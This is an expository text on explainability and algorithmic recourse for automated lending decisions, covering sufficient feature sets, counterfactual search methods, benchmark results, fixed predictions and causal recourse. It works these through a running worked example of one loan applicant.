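With exact rules, the features that keep a decision are precisely related to those that could alter it. A set of features is a minimal change if changing their values, with all other features fixed, can alter the prediction, and no smaller part of the set can do so. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that each minimal sufficient set contains at least one feature from every minimal change, and that removing any feature from the sufficient set would break this property.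 The same holds with the two kinds of set exchanged, a relationship called minimal hitting set duality.

A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every minimal change that alters the prediction. Otherwise, a person could make that change without altering any feature in the set, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible.

For Ana, the sets depend on which debts are possible:

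| Possible debts | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the six applicants | income and years together | income alone; years alone |
| The same, plus zero | income, debt and years together | income alone; debt alone; years alone |

Allowing a debt of zero adds a new way to get approval, so the sufficient set has to include debt to rule it out. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general result that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change. Debt appears in neither column of the first row and in both columns of the second.

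Changing one feature from a sufficient set is not always enough to reverse the decision. Applicant H has an income of 30, a debt of 50 and one year in the job. H scores −15, and would still score only 45 with F's income of 90. No change to a single feature, within the applicants' values, gets H approved, but changing any two can. By the duality, holding any two of H's features fixed is also enough to keep the refusal. H could therefore receive three exact explanations, each naming a different pair.

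The duality also helps with computation, since a program can derive all the sets of one kind from all the sets of the other. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to find every minimal change quickly for a decision tree with yes/no features, which is not possible in general for sufficient sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the changes first is often a faster way to find the smallest sufficient set.

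If an exact sufficient set omitted Ana's debt, that would prove that paying it off could not, by itself, get her approved. An anchor that omits her debt doesn't prove this. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) extends the duality to sets that are sufficient with high probability, and pairs them with sets of features that, when altered, change the prediction with more than a chosen probability. In the large pool where 4% of applicants have no debt, giving Ana a randomly chosen applicant's debt gets her approved 4% of the time. With a cut-off of 5%, debt alone is not one of these sets, even though a debt of zero would always get her approved.

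## How is a counterfactual explanation computed?

If a debt of zero is possible, Ana can get approved by changing only her income, only her debt or only her years in the job. A counterfactual explanation gives both the feature to change and its new value. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that the model gave output p because certain features had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and that if those features had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and all the others had stayed the same, the output would have been p′.

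The idea comes from philosophy. David Lewis argued in the 1970s that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible worlds that contain A and otherwise differ least from ours. Wachter and colleagues look for such a "closest possible world" by finding the smallest change that leads to the outcome a person wants. They also draw on philosophers' accounts of belief, in which q explains someone's belief in p if the person would stop believing p if q were false. For example, someone might believe a colleague is trustworthy only because the colleague is a Capricorn, and the star sign explains that belief even if it is mistaken. Likewise, a counterfactual explains a model's output whether or not the output is correct.

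Philosophers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds, but computing a counterfactual explanation requires choosing a measure. Altmeyer (2026) points out in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* that infinitely many inputs can lie on the approved side of the decision boundary, and the measure determines which of them is closest.

### Trading the prediction against the distance

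Let x be the person's real features, x′ a candidate with altered features, f the model and y′ the output the person wants. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the squared gap between the candidate's prediction and the target, and d is the distance between the candidate and the real person. The number λ sets how much the gap matters compared with the distance. If λ is small, the best candidate is the person unchanged, because any change increases the distance by more than it reduces the weighted gap. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the prediction is close enough to the target.

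Suppose the explainer has access to the model's scores and the target for Ana is 50. Raising her income by t adds t/15 to the distance, for reasons given below, and leaves her score 10 − t below the target. The sum λ(10 − t)² + t/15 is smallest when this gap is 1/(30λ), or at t = 0 if 1/(30λ) is more than 10.

| λ | Best income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 0.1 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
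| 1 | 49.97 | 49.97 |

The score approaches 50 but never reaches it, so the explainer has to round up or aim slightly above the cut-off. Otherwise Ana would get a "counterfactual" that still leads to a refusal.

To find the best x′ for each λ, Wachter and colleagues use an optimiser designed for training neural networks, but it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights. At each step it follows the gradient, which shows how the sum would respond to a small change in each feature, and moves the features in the direction that lowers the sum. This process may stop at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the sum further even though a lower value exists elsewhere. They therefore run the search several times from random starting values and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

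### Measuring the distance

Ana's features have different units, and ten thousand dollars of income is hard to compare with two years in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much people typically differ on that feature:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median income of the six applicants is 55. Their incomes differ from it by 5, 5, 15, 15, 25 and 35, and the median of these differences is 15. The same calculation gives 10 for debt and 2 for years in the job. Ana needs ten more points, and she has three ways to get them by changing one feature:

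| Change | Size of change | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 50 | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Debt from 10 to 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Years in job from 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

Her counterfactual explanation is therefore "If your income had been 50, the lender would have approved you." Without division by the MAD, staying two more years would be by far the closest option, with a distance of 2 against 10 for either of the others. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands would then make the income change a thousand times larger. Dividing by the MAD removes the effect of units. The MAD is also insensitive to extreme cases. If F earned 900 instead of 90, the MAD for income would still be 15.

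The distance uses absolute differences because they tend to leave most features unchanged. Each extra point of score adds 0.067 to the distance if it comes from income and 0.1 if it comes from debt or years, however much Ana has already changed that feature, so the distance is smallest when all ten points come from income. With squared scaled differences, the first small change in any feature would add almost nothing to the distance, so the best solution would change all three features. Ana would then be told that she needed an income of 45.3, a debt of 7.6 and about 2.5 years in the job, which is harder to remember and act on than a change in income alone.

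A distance of 0.67 means that the change is small compared with how much applicants differ. It doesn't mean that Ana can earn another $10,000 or that she should receive this counterfactual rather than a different one.

### The law-school example

Wachter and colleagues tested three distances on their small network, which predicts law students' first-year grades. The network's inputs are a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade, which is 0 on their scale. For one black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0, the network predicted a grade of −0.77. The table shows this student's counterfactual before and after a correction for race.

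| Distance | First output: grades, exam, race | Corrected output: grades, exam, race |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| Absolute differences, divided by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

The first outputs give race values such as −0.3 and 0.4, which are meaningless because race is coded as either 0 or 1. The network accepts any number, so the optimiser can vary race continuously. Limiting it to the range from 0 to 1 would still allow fractions. The researchers instead ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input.

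The correction didn't repair the first distance. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling it costs little to change them, even to impossible values. Two other students' corrected counterfactuals had grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Scaling by each feature's spread brought the grades back to normal, and absolute differences left them unchanged. These are the corrected counterfactuals from the last distance for all five students:

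| Student | Predicted grade | Exam score | Exam score in counterfactual | Race in counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 39.0 | 34.0 | white |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 48.0 | 32.4 | white |
| 3, black | −0.77 | 28.0 | 33.5 | white |
| 4, black | −0.83 | 28.5 | 35.8 | white |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 18.3 | 34.9 | white |

Students 1 and 2 were above average, so their counterfactuals lower the exam score. Both black students' counterfactuals change their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions depend on race. The white students' counterfactuals don't show this, even though they come from the same network.

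### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. DeepFool, a well-known method for creating them, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues describe adversarial examples as counterfactuals by a different name. Because the mathematics is shared, fast techniques for attacking large neural networks also work for explaining them.

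Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ in purpose. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, point out that an adversarial change should be invisible to people, while a counterfactual should describe something a person could do. The distance measures used to compute them usually differ too. Most attacks change many pixels by a tiny amount each, whereas a useful explanation changes a few features by a noticeable amount.

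The altered images also tend to fall just outside the range of real images, which may be why such small changes fool the model. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must describe a possible world as well as a close one, and that counterfactuals aren't yet reliable explanations for images. The same problem can occur with tabular data. Suppose a more complicated lending model had a small, stray region of approvals around an income of 40.2 and a debt of 10.3. The search would return a point in that region as Ana's nearest counterfactual. It would be a poor guide for her, but an auditor would want to know about it. Altmeyer warns that methods designed to produce plausible counterfactuals can produce them even for a fragile model, making it look more trustworthy than it is.

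### Searches that guarantee the nearest change

A gradient search isn't guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual. Exact methods are, but they need the model's formula. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the exact calculation is straightforward for linear models and hard for deep neural networks and large collections of trees.

For linear models, Ustun and colleagues use integer programming, a way of finding the best combination of discrete choices:

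1. For each feature the person can change, list the allowed new values and give each one a cost.
2. Choose exactly one option per feature, where leaving it alone is also an option.
3. Require the chosen changes, multiplied by the model's coefficients, to lift the score to the cut-off.
4. Have a solver find the cheapest combination or prove that there isn't one.

Suppose Ana can earn at most 45, can pay off debt in steps of 5 and will stay in her job at most one more year. The closest options by MAD distance are an income of 45 with a debt of 5, or an income of 45 with three years in the job, both at a distance of 0.83. If only her income could change, the solver would prove that she has no recourse. In the paper's experiments, the solver produced each answer or proof in less than a tenth of a second.

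Any cost can go into the first step. One that Ustun and colleagues propose depends on the share of people who have a higher value than the applicant:

cost of a change = ln(share above the old value / share above the new value)

The formula assigns a difficulty of ln(50/45) = 0.11 to moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income, and ln(10/5) = 0.69 to moving from the 90th to the 95th. This reflects the assumption that a rise is harder for someone already near the top.

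MACE, the method of Karimi and colleagues, works on more kinds of model. It translates the model and the distance into logic, then uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. For Ana, clearing her debt shows that there is one within 1.0. The solver would find none within 0.5, one within 0.75, none within 0.625 and one within 0.6875. These four checks place the nearest counterfactual between 0.625 and 0.6875 away, and more checks would close in on 0.67. Each check halves the interval, so about ten are enough to reach an accuracy of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Karimi and colleagues call MACE model-agnostic because it works for trees, linear models and neural networks. But the solver needs the model written out as a program, so MACE can't work from queries alone.

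Exact search is easier for models made of decision trees because their predictions change only at the trees' thresholds, so a solver can search a few intervals instead of infinitely many values. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a new solver based on constraint programming, which rules out impossible combinations as it searches. The solver performed best overall in a comparison with three earlier exact methods, including MACE, on ten datasets. A method based on logical satisfiability did particularly well on forests in which each tree casts one vote.

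The guarantee matters because, as Khouna and colleagues report, approximate searches on trees regularly miss the minimum by a wide margin, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. With an error of that size, Ana would be told to earn 140 when 50 was enough. The errors can also differ between applicants, so that one is told the true minimum while another is told to change far more than necessary. Exact methods also exist for neural networks, as *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

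### Searching with queries alone

Ana's lender could use any of these methods on its own model, but an outside adviser who can only submit applications could not. Even the gradient search does not work when the model returns only "approved" or "refused", because a tiny change in income almost never changes the decision, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. The objective of Wachter and colleagues needs only predictions, but the optimiser they use to minimise it needs a usable gradient, which decision trees lack.

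The adviser can still find Ana's counterfactual by bisection. The model refuses her at an income of 40 and approves her at 90, so the adviser tries 65, then 52.5, then 46.25. After six queries, the adviser knows that the decision switches between 49.4 and 50.2, where her ICE curve for income jumps. The adviser then repeats the search for debt and years and chooses the change with the smallest scaled distance, which gives the correct answer. This approach fails for an applicant like H, for whom changing any one feature within the range of the applicants' values isn't enough to switch the decision.

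More general query-only searches try many altered inputs at once. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Growing Spheres generates random points around the person, in an expanding sphere, until one gets the desired decision. COLS keeps altering combinations of feature values to find changes that take less effort. Such methods work on any model, but they may need a great many queries and can't guarantee that the result is the nearest.

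Another family of methods starts with real people who got the desired decision. The approved applicant closest to Ana is C, with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and six years in the job. Because C is a real person, these values are possible, but their distance from Ana's is 0.67 + 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.67, more than five times that of raising her income alone. C also owes more than Ana does, and no one would advise her to take on more debt. FACE, a method of this kind, links similar cases into a network and looks for a path from the refused person to an approved one.

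### Several counterfactuals at once

Ana may be unable to earn more but able to clear her debt, so it helps to give her more than one option. Random restarts can produce several counterfactuals, but many may be nearly the same. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, presented DiCE, which searches for a whole set at once and rewards the set for variety. It minimises

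average prediction penalty + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity

The diversity of two counterfactuals a distance D apart is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², so identical counterfactuals score zero. With Ana's scaled distance, incomes of 50 and 51 are 0.067 apart and score 0.12, while "income 50" and "no debt" are 1.67 apart and score 0.86. For larger sets, DiCE uses the determinant of a table of the pairwise similarities, 1/(1 + D), which is also zero if any two members are the same.

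DiCE also replaces the squared penalty for missing the target with one that drops to zero once the prediction is safely past the cut-off. If the target is a 100% probability of approval, a squared penalty keeps pushing the input further even after the decision has switched, so the suggested changes are larger than the person needs to make. For categories such as occupation, DiCE counts any change as a distance of 1. Dividing by the MAD would often fail here, because a yes/no feature has a MAD of zero whenever one answer is more common than the other.

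Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with random restarts on four datasets, using 500 people from each. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, even in sets of ten. On data about criminal defendants, most of the ten results from random restarts were duplicates or failed to change the prediction. DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied and therefore further from the original person. This form of DiCE relies on gradients, so it doesn't work on decision trees or on models that return only decisions.

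Integer programming can produce alternatives too. After each solution, Ustun and colleagues forbid that combination of features and solve again. For one person refused credit, the list included raising the latest payment from nothing to $790, having four months with a zero balance instead of one, or paying $515 and having two such months.

### How the methods compare

Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 methods on four datasets. Each test included up to 50 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. The table shows results for a neural network that predicts loan default from 20 features. Distance is measured in a straight line after each feature has been scaled to run from 0 to 1, and time is the total for everyone in the test, on a laptop.

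| Method | Searches by | Success | Features changed | Distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | gradient | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 38 |
| DiCE | gradient | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 349 |
| Growing Spheres | queries | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 6 |
| COLS | queries | 100% | 2.9 | 0.52 | 116 |
| FACE | real cases | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 1 |

On the neural network, the original gradient method found by far the closest counterfactuals, but it found none for 30% of the people, and the averages exclude those failures. On a linear model of the same data, it succeeded for everyone in under a second, with an average distance of 0.13 compared with 1.50 for Growing Spheres, so its advantage in distance is not just a result of excluding failures. It was also slow on the neural network, although the paper's discussion describes it as consistently taking less than a second.

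The method also changed almost eight features on average, although its distance measure is meant to keep that number low. On the defendant data, it changed only one of seven features. Ahmed and colleagues didn't have the original code and wrote their own, so the figure may partly reflect their implementation. They also left most methods at their published settings, and different settings could change the ranking.

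The COLS result may be the most useful to an outside adviser. COLS needed only queries to the model, succeeded for everyone, changed about three features and took roughly two seconds per person. In a separate test on German credit data, each method had to supply up to five alternatives per person. With a neural network, all of DiCE's alternatives worked and 98% of COLS's did, but COLS's were closer to the original person, at an average distance of 0.80 compared with 1.10 for DiCE. DiCE's alternatives were somewhat more varied but took almost four times as long to compute.

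The benchmark includes neither MACE nor the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, so it can't show how much time guaranteeing the nearest counterfactual adds. Methods without that guarantee can still be slow. Feature Tweak, an early one for tree-based models, took more than 11 hours on the loan-default data.

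## Which counterfactual should a person be given?

The lender's model would have approved Ana if she had earned 50, owed nothing or been in the job for four years. All three counterfactuals are true, but each suggests a different reason for the refusal. If the lender mentions income, Ana will conclude that she earns too little and may look for a better-paid job. If it mentions debt, she will conclude that she owes too much, although she owes less than anyone except B. If it mentions her years in the job, she may wait.

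Many other rows would also score at least 50, such as an income of 45 with a debt of 5, and the distance measure determines which one a search returns. If the six applicants' incomes had a MAD of 5 instead of 15, the income change would be 2.0 away from Ana instead of 0.67, and the search would return a change in debt or years instead, even though Ana and the model stayed the same. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals.

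The right choice also depends on whether the person wants recourse or wants to contest the decision. Suppose the lender recorded Ana's debt as 10 when she had already paid it off. "Had your debt been zero" would expose the mistake, while "Had your income been 50" would lead her to try to earn more. The search for counterfactuals can't identify which entry is wrong, and in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find such errors.

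The lender also has its own interests. Most lenders set an interest rate as well as deciding on approval, and Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the counterfactual that leads to its most profitable loan. The applicant may never learn that a cheaper loan was possible, or that it required different changes. More generally, a party that controls the model can make its explanations look harmless, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that outside auditors can rarely detect this.

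### Criteria for choosing

The table compares five of Ana's counterfactuals, using the distance scaled by the MAD. The last column gives the distance to the nearest approved applicant, who is C in every case.

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance from Ana | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50 | 1 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| Debt 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.67 |
| 4 years in job | 1 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
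| Income 45, debt 5 | 2 | 0.83 | 3.83 |
| Income 45, 3 years in job | 2 | 0.83 | 2.83 |

A search for the smallest change stops as soon as the decision switches, so it picks an income of 50 and leaves Ana exactly at the cut-off, with no margin. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) therefore measures the gap between the new score and the cut-off as a separate property.

The search can add a penalty for each feature it alters, to keep the number of changes low. Suppose Ana can't earn more than 45. The closest options then change two features, while clearing her debt or waiting two years changes only one. With a penalty above 0.17 per feature, the search returns one of these single-feature options, which is simpler for Ana to follow but a larger change overall.

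To make counterfactuals plausible, the search can favour those close to real cases. By that standard, waiting two years is the best of the five and clearing the debt is the worst, because nobody in the data owes less than 5. Yet paying off a small debt may be the easiest thing for Ana to do. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, prove that, for any one model, counterfactuals that stay close to real data require larger changes. In their experiments, though, such counterfactuals remained valid more often under other models that predict about equally well.

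Some changes are impossible however close they are, so the search needs rules. If a is the change in a feature, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, write them like this:

- the number of dependents should not change: a = 0
- a person who has applied before can't undo it: a ≥ 0
- two more years of account history make the person two years older, so one change forces another

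Each rule removes options, which can push the nearest remaining counterfactual further away or leave none. Barocas and colleagues warn that a rule against altering race can make a decision that depended on race look as if it depended on something the applicant could control. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) notes that the list of unchangeable features may differ between stakeholders. For example, an auditor looking for age discrimination would let age vary.

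Wachter and colleagues accept that a varied set of counterfactuals is often more informative than the single closest one. DiCE includes variety in its objective, but the changes it suggests are larger as a result. *A multi-criteria approach* instead pools the results of nine methods and selects among them by several criteria at once. Its selections were competitive with those of the best single methods, but somebody still has to decide how much each criterion matters.

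### Four assumptions about the person

These criteria all compare rows of data, but Ana has to act in the world. Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual advice is useful only under assumptions that its advocates rarely state, including these:

1. A change in a feature corresponds to an action.
2. Distance in the data measures effort.
3. A person can change one feature and keep the others as they are.
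4. The explainer knows enough about the person's life to pick a suitable change.

A counterfactual sometimes corresponds to a clear action. For example, someone who needs fewer lines of credit can cancel a card. But Ana could raise her income by asking for a raise, working longer hours or changing employer, and each takes a different amount of time. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who would qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. But an applicant who needs the loan now and can move to a better-paid job at once may prefer to be told the income counterfactual.

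Distance is a poor measure of effort, partly because it depends on the lender's data. A year in the job might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Even a scale based on actual effort would be wrong for some people, because the same change can be easy for one applicant and hard for another.

Features rarely change one at a time. If Ana stays in her job another year and gets a raise of 5, her score is 45 − 10 + 15 = 50 and the lender approves her, although her income is still below the 50 in her counterfactual. If she takes a new job that pays 55, her score is 55 − 10 + 0 = 45 and the lender refuses her again. An explanation that mentions only income doesn't warn her of this, and she may not know that the lender counts years in the job.

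Even a feasible change can be bad for the person who makes it. Someone who plans to move to a job with better health insurance would be worse off if she stayed in her current job to get a loan. To account for this, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice meant to respect her autonomy requires the lender either to guess what is good for her or to intrude on her privacy.

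They also warn that going further in the recommended direction may not help. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found this in a loan model built with XGBoost, software that combines many decision trees. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of $4,100 and, if only their income changed, would be approved only by earning at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn such a pattern. The model was trained on public data and didn't come from a lender, so they may be right about deployed models, but ordinary training doesn't prevent it.

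According to this argument, a counterfactual can be true of the model and still be bad advice. The argument is most convincing for features such as income, which a person can change in several ways, each with side effects.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Before resigning, Ana could enter an income of 55 with zero years in the job and learn that the lender would refuse her. Barocas and colleagues see the appeal of such tools, but expect firms to resist them because enough queries would reveal the model. They also suggest that lenders could disclose how they generate explanations, that the law could oblige lenders to act in the applicant's best interests, as a lawyer must, and that researchers could document which steps worked for earlier applicants in similar positions.

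### Asking people what they can change

Another reply is to ask the person before searching. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, first checked whether there is anything to gain. In a pilot with 20 crowd-workers, the counterfactual people preferred was the nearest one in only 64% of cases. They then had 41 participants work through credit scenarios, and used choices between pairs of options to estimate a personal weight w for each feature:

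personal distance = sum over features k of wₖ × |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The range is the gap between the feature's lowest and highest values, and is used in the same way as the MAD. If Ana found it twice as hard to raise her income as to change her debt by the same distance, the income change would count as 1.33 instead of 0.67, and clearing her debt would be closer. A model that first discards unacceptable options and then ranks the rest by personal distance predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. The participants judged imaginary loans, so they never had to carry out their choices.

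Weights can't rule out a change. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) separate hard constraints, which rule out changing a feature, from soft ones, which make changing it less attractive. They used partly synthetic loan data with four changeable features (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration) and gave each simulated person a random subset of these. An exhaustive search had to find a plausible counterfactual or report failure. A faster method, based on neural networks, favoured plausible counterfactuals but didn't require them.

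| Features the person can change | Exhaustive search: people with a solution | Fast method: people with a solution | Fast method: plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two changeable features, the fast method still seems to help almost everyone, but about half of its results are less likely combinations of feature values than the ones people started with. Average cost hardly reflects the problem because it covers only people who got a solution. In the exhaustive search, it rose only from 0.057 to 0.077.

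Soft constraints did less damage but gave less protection. When the exhaustive search ignored people's rankings, 61% of them got advice to change the feature they least wanted to change. When it used the rankings, the figure was still between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the penalty rose with dislike. With the rankings, the fast method's figure fell from 85% to below 5%, but its results became much less plausible. A person who ranks a feature last because they can't change it may therefore still get advice to change it.

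Accounting for personal constraints can also reveal unfairness that an average would miss if it treated everyone's constraints as identical. In one scenario, Budde and colleagues gave 90% of white applicants and 5% of the others a more favourable set of changeable features. Race affected nothing else in the data, but the counterfactuals still differed in cost and plausibility between the groups.

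These preferences were all simulated, so the results show how constraints affect a search but not how many applicants have those constraints. *Personalized Causal Recourse* (Tampieri, De Toni and Giudici, 2026) goes further and uses questions to estimate how one person's features affect each other. Such a system could learn that Ana can raise her income only by getting a new job, but it has so far been tested only on simulated answers.

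### People with no way to get approved

For some people, no permitted change would reverse the model's decision. Kothari and colleagues show how an accurate model can cause this unintentionally. In their invented example, a lender knows only whether applicants are 60 or over and whether they have applied before. Of the 42 people for whom both are true, 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid. Most people in the other three groups repaid, so the most accurate model refuses exactly those 42. They can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so their predictions are fixed, even for the 15 who would have repaid.

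A lender sees repayments only from people it approves, so people denied by a fixed prediction can't build the record that would prove the model wrong. Fixed predictions are not always bad, though. A model that filters harmful content should not change its prediction because someone alters superficial details of a post.

Kothari and colleagues find fixed predictions by listing every row that a person could reach under the rules and querying the model on each. Suppose Ana could raise her income to 45 and pay her debt down to 5, but needs the loan too soon to gain another year in the job. With steps of 5, she can reach four rows, which score 40, 45, 45 and 50, so she has recourse. If she can't pay off any debt, only two rows remain and the lender refuses both, which proves that her prediction is fixed. The proof doesn't require access to the model's workings, but the list must be finite, so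 continuous features must first be divided into steps.

Kothari and colleagues applied this test to three public credit datasets, using only rules that hold for everybody, and compared the results with DiCE's advice. All figures are percentages of the people the model refused.

| Data | Model | No path to approval | DiCE's advice was impossible | DiCE missed an existing path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
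| Home-equity credit | logistic | 22.2 | 34.4 | 21.0 |
| Home-equity credit | XGBoost | 22.3 | 42.1 | 21.1 |
| Home-equity credit | random forest | 31.3 | 29.5 | 19.8 |
| German credit | logistic | 7.4 | 16.6 | 0.9 |
| German credit | XGBoost | 7.1 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| German credit | random forest | 28.6 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | logistic | 15.6 | 34.6 | 4.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5 | 34.7 | 5.0 |
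| Give Me Some Credit | random forest | 0.2 | 57.7 | 2.3 |

Impossible advice is the more harmful error, because it looks like a normal answer to the applicant. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues, which works only on the logistic models, gave impossible advice to between 2.2% and 41.1% of refused people. Both methods can obey rules about one feature at a time, but not rules that link features, such as account history and age. Ignoring those links hides almost all fixed predictions. On the home-equity data, approval seemed possible for about 99% of refused people under single-feature rules, but it was actually possible for only 77.8%.

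These percentages are minimums, since real applicants face personal constraints as well. They also depend heavily on the model. With XGBoost on the same home-equity data, Cheon and colleagues found that 53.1% of refused people had no path, compared with 22.3% in the table.

For the logistic model on that data, Cheon and colleagues also counted how many features refused people would have to change to get approval. One was enough for 41.0%, 36.8% had to change at least two together, and 22.2% had no path to approval. Lenders often base their reason codes on scores of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. No single feature could reverse the decision in 92.7% of the four-item lists produced with LIME and 77.3% of those produced with SHAP, another popular scoring method. Even a perfect list would have failed for the 59.0% of people whom no single change could help, so the scoring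 method explains only the failures above that rate.

They propose ranking features by responsiveness instead, the share of permitted changes to a feature that lead to approval. If Ana could earn 45, 50, 55 or 60, three of the four would lead to approval, so income scores 3/4. With possible debts of 5 and 0, debt scores 1/2, and if she can add only one year in the job, years score 0. Her list would contain income and debt. An applicant whose features all score 0 would get no list. This avoids giving false hope, but the lender would have to explain the refusal in some other way.

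When there are too many possible changes to list, an explainer can test a random sample instead. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) develops this approach for changes to several features at once. In one of their tests, Cheon and colleagues tried 500 random permitted changes per feature. If all 500 fail, the explainer can be 99% confident that at most 1% of such changes would succeed, though a rare successful change could still exist.

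Testing real applicants one by one can also miss people who haven't applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* presents a method that searches whole groups, such as men aged 21 to 25, for any possible member without recourse. In 37.4% of the groups it examined in the home-equity data, every training case had recourse but some possible member did not. The method works only on linear models, but it needs no data about individuals. In Pennsylvania's published risk score for sentencing, it found two groups, defined by age and gender, that could not get a low-risk rating whatever their criminal history.

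A lender that finds fixed predictions can choose a different model. In Kothari and colleagues' tests on the home-equity data, the random forest and XGBoost were about equally accurate, but the forest gave more people fixed predictions. In *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), the lender sets a target for the share of refused people who should have a manageable way to reverse the decision. The system trains several tree-based models, checks each on people outside its training data, and keeps the most accurate one that meets the target with high confidence. With a target of 70%, it succeeded in 11 of 12 simulated settings, compared with 2 for the earlier method RABIT.

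"Affordable" here means that the changes add up to no more than a set number of percentile points. With a limit of 20, Ana could move from the 40th to the 60th percentile of income, or move 10 points each on income and debt. The guarantee therefore assumes that distance in the data measures a person's effort, an assumption that Barocas and colleagues questioned.

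## Will following the advice change the decision?

The lender tells Ana that an income of 50 would have been enough. She finds an employer who pays 50 and applies again. Her years in the job are now 0, so her score is 50 − 10 + 0 = 40, the same as before, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed an income of 60 in a new job to be approved.

### Recommending actions instead of feature values

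Karimi and colleagues, who used salaries and savings to show that a counterfactual can overstate the raise a person needs, want recourse to recommend interventions. The search then looks for the cheapest action a that leads to approval once its effects on other features are included:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x after a and its consequences) = approval

They prove that changing the features listed in a counterfactual produces the row it describes if, and in general only if, those features influence no others. Otherwise, the resulting changes in other features may help, as the extra savings did, or cancel the benefit. In another of their examples, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude. But the temperature falls by about one degree for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield may not improve at all.

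Working out the consequences requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. For Ana, imagine that

debt = 0.5 × income − 5 + u

where u stands for everything else that affects how much a person borrows. The calculation has three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the person's hidden circumstances. With an income of 40, a typical applicant owes 15. Ana owes 10, so her u is −5.
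2. Apply the action. Set her income to 50.
3. Predict the consequences. Her u stays at −5, so her debt rises to 25 − 5 − 5 = 15. Her score is 50 − 15 + 10 = 45, and the lender refuses her.

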